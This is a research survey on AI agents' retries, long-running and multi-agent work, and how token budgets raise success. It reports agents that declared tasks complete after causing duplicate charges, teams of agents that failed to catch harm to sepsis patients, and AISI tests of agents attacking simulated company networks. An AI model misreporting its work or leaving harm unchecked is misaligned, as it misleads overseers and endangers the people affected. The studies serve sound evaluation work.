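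Independent sampling did slightly better with only a handful of answers, but informed retries did better with large numbers. They matched the success rate of 2,048 independent answers with roughly 1,200 responses. This is probably because, on the problems still unsolved by then, the model keeps producing the same few wrong answers, and independent sampling gives it no information that they are wrong.

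The saving in computation is probably smaller than 1.7 times, because a retry also has to process the failed answer. The result contradicts the assumption that a failure in the context can only hurt, but it covers one small model and a single competition, with a verifier that always had the right answer. It may not carry over to agents, because one rejected answer to a mathematics problem adds much less to the context than a long history of failed commands.

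Training can make models better at learning from a failed attempt. Dao and colleagues trained models on pairs of attempts and rewarded a correct second answer without rewarding the failed first one. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of second answers that repeated the first soon fell to nearly zero. It fell less in one run of a smaller model. The trained models also improved on the first try. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0% on its first try across seven benchmarks, compared with 28.8% after standard reinforcement learning.

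### When a retry does damage

The failed attempts described so far used up only computation because they took place in a resettable setting, where every attempt can start from the same state, such as a fresh copy of the date program. In a stateful setting, the effects of earlier attempts remain. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, may still be on its way, or may have gone through with only the confirmation lost. In the last case, a second request would charge the customer again.

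An agent can guard against duplicate actions by checking the state of the world before it retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports a test of this precaution in a simulator, with one Google model and two office tasks. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, an agent that retried without checking caused duplicates in 72% of runs and completed the task in 64%. An agent that checked before each retry caused duplicates in 20% of runs and completed the task every time.

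The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the check, because the researchers had told the first agent to retry blindly. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs. In a further test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, while an agent that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded in about 72%. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance, but the benefit evidently came from the check.

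*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking before resending a request cannot always prevent a duplicate. If the first request was lost, the agent must eventually resend it to finish the task. If the request was only slow and takes effect after the point when the agent would resend it, every check until then gives the same result as if it had been lost, so the agent resends it and causes a duplicate. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit.

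Li measured this problem in 25,930 runs of nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email. When only the confirmation was lost, so a check would show that the action had gone through, frontier models instructed to act exactly once caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs. Weaker models did so in 18%. When the request was still in transit, frontier models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so a person reading its report would not have learned of the duplicate.

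The established remedy for duplicates is built into the service. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request, and carry out at most one request with any given key. The agent can safely repeat a request if it uses the same key. When every simulated service accepted such keys, Li's agents attached them 98% of the time, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

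*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests whether models use the key correctly. Under its rule, a retry is justified only if the service guarantees that requests with the same key will not take effect more than once, or if reliable evidence shows that the first request ended without effect and cannot take effect later. A search that finds nothing meets neither condition. The benchmark also counts work left undone, because otherwise an agent that never retried would get a perfect score.

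In four simulated software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra made the correct retry in 40 out of 40 decisions in every version of the test. GPT-5.6 Luna did too, except when the researchers added a line showing a second, invalid key. Luna still used the right key 39 times out of 40 when the line called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but only 10 times out of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". With that second label, Luna used the invalid key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. The prompt spelled out the service's rules, which were the same in both versions.

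### Which feedback helps

Feedback is most useful when it is immediate. In the 20-step task, an agent that sees each failure immediately, and can retry the step with no loss of reliability until it works, needs about 21 steps on average. If it learns only at the end that something went wrong, it has to repeat all 20 steps, and needs about 56 on average to get a successful run. The agent also has to guess which step was at fault.

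Exact feedback can also help, but the evidence is mixed. Woo and colleagues describe an experiment in which one model repaired 36 of 50 tasks, up from 14, when the feedback listed the permitted alternatives. They also cite work on agents that write database queries, where the database's raw error messages did about as well as more carefully prepared ones. Detecting the failure and trying again mattered more there than how the message was prepared. For Gumaan's smallest models, even a message that named the correct argument barely changed how likely they were to repeat the call.

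Agents are much more likely to miss an error when the tool doesn't report it. Kraishan inserted faults into 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares. When the tool returned an explicit error, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, they did so in 58.8%. Some of those reactions were probably luck, since agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault. Telling the agent in the prompt to check every result made no difference.

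The wrong values did not clearly lower recovery in Kraishan's tasks, but missed errors would matter a great deal in a long task where every step has to succeed. If the agent in the 20-step example noticed 91.3% of its failed steps and retried each of those once, with the same chance of success as the first attempt, it would complete the task 88% of the time. If it noticed 58.8%, it would complete the task 64% of the time. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that false alarms are harmless, when an agent that believes a correct step has failed may break it by trying to repair it.

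*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. Every task could still be solved, for example by retrying, using a second tool or cross-checking sources, but the best model solved only 51%. Hints aimed at the particular fault helped agents solve many of the tasks they had failed, while extra rounds of reflection and reasoning helped less. Tian and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty was working out what had gone wrong.

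## How do agents keep working for days, alone or in teams?

An agent that can recover from a failed step may still stop long before it finishes a large job. Its context window may fill up, it may lose track of the goal, or the model may end its turn with nothing to start it again. Developers have ordinary remedies for all three problems. By 2026, single agents were working for weeks without help, and teams of agents had taken days to finish mathematical projects that people had expected to take years.

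### What stops a long run

If the context window holds a million tokens and each round of the loop adds 2,000, the agent runs out of room after 500 rounds. To make more room, the model summarizes the older part of its history, and the scaffold replaces the original text with the summary. This is called compaction. If it shrinks the whole history to 20,000 tokens, the agent has room for another 490 rounds, and the scaffold can repeat the process as often as necessary.

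Each compaction loses detail, and later summaries are partly summaries of earlier ones. If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving each compaction, it has only a 5% chance of surviving 300. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a run that lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of compactions. It was the longest run of FormaTheoria, a system developed by a team mainly from Tsinghua University that turns published mathematics into proofs a computer can check.

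Developers therefore have agents keep important information in files outside the context. In the date program, a notes file might record that century years need their own rule and that an earlier patch broke the handling of the year 2000. A task list shows what is finished and what comes next. After a compaction, or at the start of a new session, the agent reads both files. Noqta, a software agency, describes sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code that last several days, with the agent keeping such notes in the project's folder.

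An agent's notes can be wrong, for instance when it marks an unfinished task as done. Rerunning the tests exposes some of these mistakes. Agents also save versions of the code with Git, usually after the tests pass, so they can return to a working version if a later change breaks something.

Models also tend to stop early. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, covers turns that end before the work is done. OpenAI published the prompt that led one of its models to prove a 50-year-old conjecture, and an expert quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* thought most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in enough effort. If the whole program crashes, a reminder to continue won't help, but a timer like those that run nightly backups can start a new session that picks up from the notes.

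### Products that keep running

Several products now use these methods. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how the Japanese company Rakuten builds custom agents for its teams with Claude Managed Agents. Another product, Claude Tag, puts people and agents in a shared workspace. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, the people set the strategy and Claude carries out the work. Claude Code has also supported teams of agents since early 2026. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) explains that a lead agent can give research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel.

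Hobbyists can run agents around the clock too. *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes making a computer game. By November 2026, agents on several computers were working day and night and completing about eight code changes a day. Corwin spent an hour a night playing the game to see whether it was fun. A year earlier, Corwin had spent that hour trying to finish a single feature.

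These accounts come from a seller and from enthusiasts, and test results are more mixed. Desai, an engineer at Abundant AI, presented a set of very large coding tasks, of which the best system had solved only 26%. The average attempt used 31 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million.

### One agent for 19 days

The longest of these runs by a single agent comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR. The agent has to rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its version against visible tests. Epoch AI then scores the result on those tests and on hidden ones.

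Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need two to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help and used $2,600 of computation, or less than $6 an hour.

A long run can still fail. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% when it launched, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Most attempts in the original study had a budget of a billion tokens, while the current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days.

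Epoch AI used a simple scaffold with a ReAct loop and compaction, a command line, a file editor and a tool for running the visible tests. Those tests probably did a lot to keep the agent on course, because an agent that has lost the details of last week's work can rerun them to find out what is still missing. Few jobs come with such a complete specification. The original programs are also public, so the models may have seen their code in training. But memorization doesn't seem to explain most of the results, since agents rewrote some programs with no sign of memorization and failed on others that had signs of it.

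### How a team differs from parallel attempts

Parallel attempts all do the same job, and the operator keeps one result. In a team, a coordinator divides the job, and the agents use one another's results. The coordinator may be a person, an agent or a shared list of tasks.

Suppose a proof needs ten smaller results, called lemmas, and an agent working on a lemma has a 50% chance of proving it each day. A single agent proving them one at a time needs 20 days on average. If ten agents each try to write the whole proof separately, the fastest needs about 14 days. If each agent takes one lemma and shares the result, they have all ten after about five days.

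Sharing helps even if the lemmas have to be proved in order. All ten agents can try the first lemma, and on almost any day at least one of them will prove it. The others then move on to the second without proving the first themselves. The team finishes in about ten days. This assumes that the agents' chances are independent and that a proof checker immediately shows which agents have succeeded.

Without coordination, agents lose much of the advantage because they duplicate work. If ten agents each choose one of the ten lemmas at random, they cover only six or seven on average.

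### Three teams in mathematics

Some of the best-documented teams worked on mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can verify each piece. Anthropic had agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the same kind of work on the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a new result, that the equations for fluid flow can break down even when the motion starts smoothly.

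| Project | Agents | Time | Scale | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat (Anthropic) | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens | Set the goal and sometimes the priorities |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million lines of Lean | Supplied a plan and directed the agents |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean proof | 130 billion output tokens | Chose the problem, moved agents to it and passed ideas between groups |

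Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so the agents had to translate known mathematics into Lean. In their first, failed attempts, they made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes the platform as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The tree shows which statements still need a proof, so an agent can choose one without remembering the project's history. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find results to reuse.

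Prove2Me stores statements separately from their proofs, so one agent can use a lemma while another is still trying to prove it. If the lemma is false, any work that relies on it may be wasted. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that on the ninth day an agent found a false statement in one branch of the proof. The agents corrected it and finished the branch in less than three hours. The next day, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks, largely because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

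The human team wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the company's current top model at $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the six billion output tokens would cost $240,000, not counting the text the agents read. The same announcement reports that Fable 5.2 formalized the theorem in 30 hours, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof. The newer run used a different model as well as more agents, so the time saved can't be attributed to the larger team alone.

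Axiom's staff gave their agents more guidance. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the agents' initial plan, which drew on 139 papers and books. The agents could not simply copy the published arguments, because 34 noteworthy problems needed a correction or a different route. FormaTheoria's developers, who were working on the same classification, had formalized four of its major theorems in seven months by August 2026. One developer said that the complete classification was still a very long way off. Axiom announced a formalization of the complete classification in October.

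OpenAI's team had to find a proof that nobody had written before. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow in the Navier–Stokes problem always stays smooth, and asked other groups for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that eventually found the answer.

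The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

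It is unclear how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI was also using a new and much stronger model and did not report what one agent or a hundred could have done on the same problem. The proof also drew heavily on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already found singularities in related equations, but with forces not smooth enough for the prize problem.

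### Which work divides well

Work divides well when each part has a clear input and a result that someone can check separately. In Lean, for example, an agent can use a theorem without reading its proof. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

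The date program is too small to divide among several agents. In a complete calendar application, one agent could write the date calculations, another the reminders and a third the display, but they would first have to agree on how to store a date. If one later changed that format, all three parts might break. Debugging is also hard to divide when each fix reveals the next bug.

FormaTheoria runs independent tasks in parallel, proves a shared prerequisite only once and makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. According to 韩, this was 4.2 times faster than working without parallel tasks.

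Dependencies between results also limit how much adding agents can speed up the work. One of the system's proofs contained 30,298 definitions and results, and the longest chain of dependencies among them had 458 levels. If every item took the same time and had to wait for the items it depended on, even an unlimited number of agents could finish at most 66 times faster than one. Prove2Me avoids some of this waiting by letting agents use statements that haven't been proved yet.

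### Duplicated work and errors that spread

Even well-organized teams duplicate work. After the Fermat proof was finished, one agent estimated it would take about a week to remove duplicates so that Lean could check the whole proof in a single environment. The proof had about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. On the last day of the Fermat project, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued that a particular case would work instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to use the lemma in a proof. Lean would have rejected any false proof of the lemma, but the agents could have spent a long time trying to prove it.

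Prove2Me also checked each statement separately, so a "proved" label on the final theorem did not guarantee that all the pieces fitted together. Soon after the last step was proved, Claude told the project's readers this and said that an independent check would recompile the whole proof.

Agents working for different people may have no shared plan. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can make results worse for the group, for example when the agents compete for the same computers or for a place in the queue to merge their code. A team lead could help, but systems without a common owner may not have one.

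### Why agents in teams check less

An agent may also leave a problem alone because it is part of another agent's job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams could behave less ethically than one agent running the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies.

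In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating that many would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while a $1,000 average allows only 14 treatments. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

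In each team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts, and the eight coding agents could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

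The pattern differed on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, were less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and were less likely to try to fix the harm once they found it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points.

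This analysis shows a correlation and depends on labels from another Claude model, which read the transcripts knowing how each run had ended. The labelling model had to support every positive label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file.

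On the sepsis task, teams with this combination scored 32 points higher on safety than the ordinary team, while a single agent scored 24 points higher. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15. The document did not lead to more testing, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. On the news task, the combination brought teams of four of the five models close to the single-agent score, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

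The conflict between the two goals affects how to interpret these scores. A team that caught fewer sepsis cases also spent less, but the researchers treated the single agent's choice as correct. A coder that stays within its assigned part is following instructions, as operators often want. In the Fermat project, by contrast, some agents reviewed other agents' statements and Lean checked every proof, so finding faults was part of the work.

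Similar remedies helped outside programming. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write ten consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients, such as one that wanted to evade sanctions. Teams running Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the whole team raised the teams' ethics score above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller even before this change. All the models tested were versions of Claude, so we don't know whether teams running other companies' models behave the same way.

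## How much more can an agent do when it is given a larger budget?

A run of 19 days or a team of 10,000 agents costs far more than one short attempt, and the extra tokens don't always raise the success rate. Testers can measure the benefit by plotting an agent's success rate against its budget, which gives a capability curve. For some kinds of work the curve is still rising at tens of millions of tokens, while for others it flattens before 16,000.

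### Reading a capability curve

Suppose a tester has an agent make 20 attempts at adding a feature to a calendar application, with a limit of 16 million tokens each. Two attempts succeed within one million tokens, five within four million and nine within 16 million. The tester can draw the whole curve from this one batch by counting every attempt still unfinished at a smaller budget as a failure:

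success rate at budget b = attempts that succeeded within b tokens / all attempts

The agent's success rate is 10% at one million tokens, 25% at four million and 45% at 16 million. A tester who had stopped at four million would have had the correct rate for that budget, but only a lower bound on what the agent can do with more. The rate was still rising at 16 million, so 45% is probably a lower bound too.

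*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) treats a curve as flat when, over the last doubling of the budget, success rises at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because the scaffold may be limiting it, for example by ending runs after a fixed number of turns or by summarizing the history badly.

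Using the early part of a long run to estimate how an agent would perform on a smaller budget can slightly understate its ability. METR reminds agents to submit their work when they are close to running out of tokens, and some models' scores jump at that point. With a smaller limit, the reminder would have come earlier and might have prompted an acceptable submission.

The scoring can also overstate an agent's ability. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers and counted an attempt as a success if any answer was right, even one the agent later replaced. Under this scoring, the success rate can never fall as the budget grows. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. Hacking tasks usually avoid this problem because the agent can tell when it has succeeded.

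### Hacking tests with 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, most agents gained little from a large budget in security tests, because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from errors. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reported in March 2026 that this had changed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organization tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns, or rounds of the loop. Both shortened the agents' histories during long runs.

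Each doubling of AISI's token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 55% would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would have made those tasks look too hard for the models. With the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so at least part of the improvement came from the models themselves.

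A single attempt was fairly cheap. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most harder ones and close to $100 on a few. The total cost grows mainly through repeated attempts. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 70 tasks cost $3,500 per model.

The two organizations made enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. They also tested agents only on computer security tasks, where feedback is unusually clear.

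### Software, mathematics and medicine

AISI then ran similar tests in other fields. It reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, a budget of up to five million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

The full paper, by McFadyen and colleagues, covers six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts per task in a simple ReAct scaffold. In five attempts, the agent learned after each answer whether it was right, and in the other five it learned only that the scaffold had saved the answer. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget testers commonly use and the largest in the study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

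| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
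| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond the usual level would add little on either software benchmark. The last column suggests that this is true of SWE-Bench Pro but not of TerminalBench, where the gain was small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. All six models' TerminalBench curves were still rising at ten million tokens. The TerminalBench slope is a rough estimate because it comes from such a short stretch of the curve. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

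On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps little when an agent can't check its own work. This explanation is probably incomplete, because even agents that received a score after each answer gained only 0.5 points. They may already have known most of what they could contribute. In runs without a score, agents sometimes found a good answer and then made it worse.

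Feedback made more of a difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Some of the difference may come from guessing, since an agent that is told its answer is wrong can keep submitting others.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on these five benchmarks and AISI's hacking tasks, and newer models solved more tasks on all six. They also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of the six, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A test with a small budget is therefore likely to underestimate new models more than old ones and make progress look slower than it is. However, AISI estimates that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

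### Longer tasks need more tokens

An agent usually needs more tokens for a task that takes a person longer. AISI checked this on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks by taking the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. Even these runs used more tokens on longer tasks, so wasteful runs don't fully explain the increase. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

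AISI describes the number of tokens an agent needs as a power law of the time the task takes a person, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. At that rate, a task that takes a person 60 times as long would need 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's round figures rise faster, from millions of tokens for an hour's work to billions for a week's. Longer tasks clearly need more tokens, but an operator couldn't use these estimates to set an exact budget.

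Because the longest tasks run out of tokens first, a small budget also lowers an agent's time horizon. To estimate a horizon, testers fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR's version is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives the model roughly a one-in-four chance on a ten-hour task.

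AISI uses the stricter 80% horizon for its hacking tasks. For the most capable models in its study, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The 14-hour estimate goes beyond the evidence in the task collection. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the longest task at 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens, so the tests did not show at what length it would begin to fail.

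The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Across a year of new models, the trend in AISI's horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, using the smaller budget so that it could compare models over several years.

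### METR's horizons of November 2026

The latest estimates for software come from Kinniment and colleagues at METR. In November 2026, they reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its older collection could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

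The 27-hour figure does not apply to work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

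*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside test of METR's method, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ in speed, a horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so one estimated at 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62.

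A tenfold increase in human time may also be a bigger step in difficulty for long tasks than for short ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

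### Software tasks that gain little

METR has also found cases where a larger budget made little difference. When METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, performance had not clearly levelled off at the original limit of 8 million tokens, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also given 32 million tokens, gained only modestly beyond 5 million.

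These results seem to contradict AISI's, but task length may explain much of the difference. If an agent needs a few million tokens to do an hour of human work, a budget of 8 million is enough for many of the tasks that a model with a horizon of two or three hours can do. The remaining tasks may be too hard for it at any budget. On MirrorCode's much longer tasks, agents made progress with up to a billion tokens.

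The models' age may also matter. Both of METR's checks used models from late 2025, and AISI found that later models gained more from long runs. Still, Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the newer models in the March hacking study, so age can't be the whole explanation. Persistence may help more in hacking than in ordinary software work, because an agent can test one idea after another and gets immediate confirmation when it breaks in.

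### Simulated company networks

AISI also tests whether agents can carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. The best known of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model in AISI's tests completed the attack with a budget under 30 million tokens. The usual limit is 100 million, and AISI expected recent models to do even better with more.

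The table shows how many attempts completed the whole attack.

| Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

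The Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 results date from May 2026. The Kimi K3 result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. By then, the best result on The Last Ones was 7 out of 10.

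The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were small networks with no defenders watching for intruders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI gave the agents initial access to both networks, and The Last Ones also contained a deliberate attack path. A success therefore shows that an agent can attack a small, weakly protected network once it is inside, but not that it could defeat an alert security team.

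Zero Energy, the newest and hardest network, has stronger protections and no planted attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. A technical fault unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder had reported a few months earlier that this model had the best result on The Last Ones.

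*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) puts the median for GPT-6.2 Astra at 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours per run. This means that at least six of the model's 12 successful runs went over 50 million tokens, the limit in the March study. Under that limit, AISI would have counted those runs as failures, and the score would have been 50% or lower.

Zero Energy is still easier to attack than many real networks. Its computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's standard protections, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most organizations now rely on cloud services. However, AISI expects that a better scaffold, a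 larger budget or human guidance could improve the agents' results.

### When a larger budget stops paying

A success rate does not show whether a larger budget is worth its price. Irregular proposes cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50.

As the budget grows, this cost usually falls at first and later rises. Suppose an operator makes 100 attempts at $1 per million tokens. Ten attempts would succeed after two million tokens, 30 after five million and another ten after 20 million, while the other 50 would never succeed. Each attempt stops when it succeeds or reaches its token limit.

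| Limit per attempt (tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | $100 | No successes |
| 2 million | 10 | $200 | $20.00 |
| 5 million | 40 | $470 | $11.75 |
| 20 million | 50 | $1,370 | $27.40 |
| 50 million | 50 | $2,870 | $57.40 |

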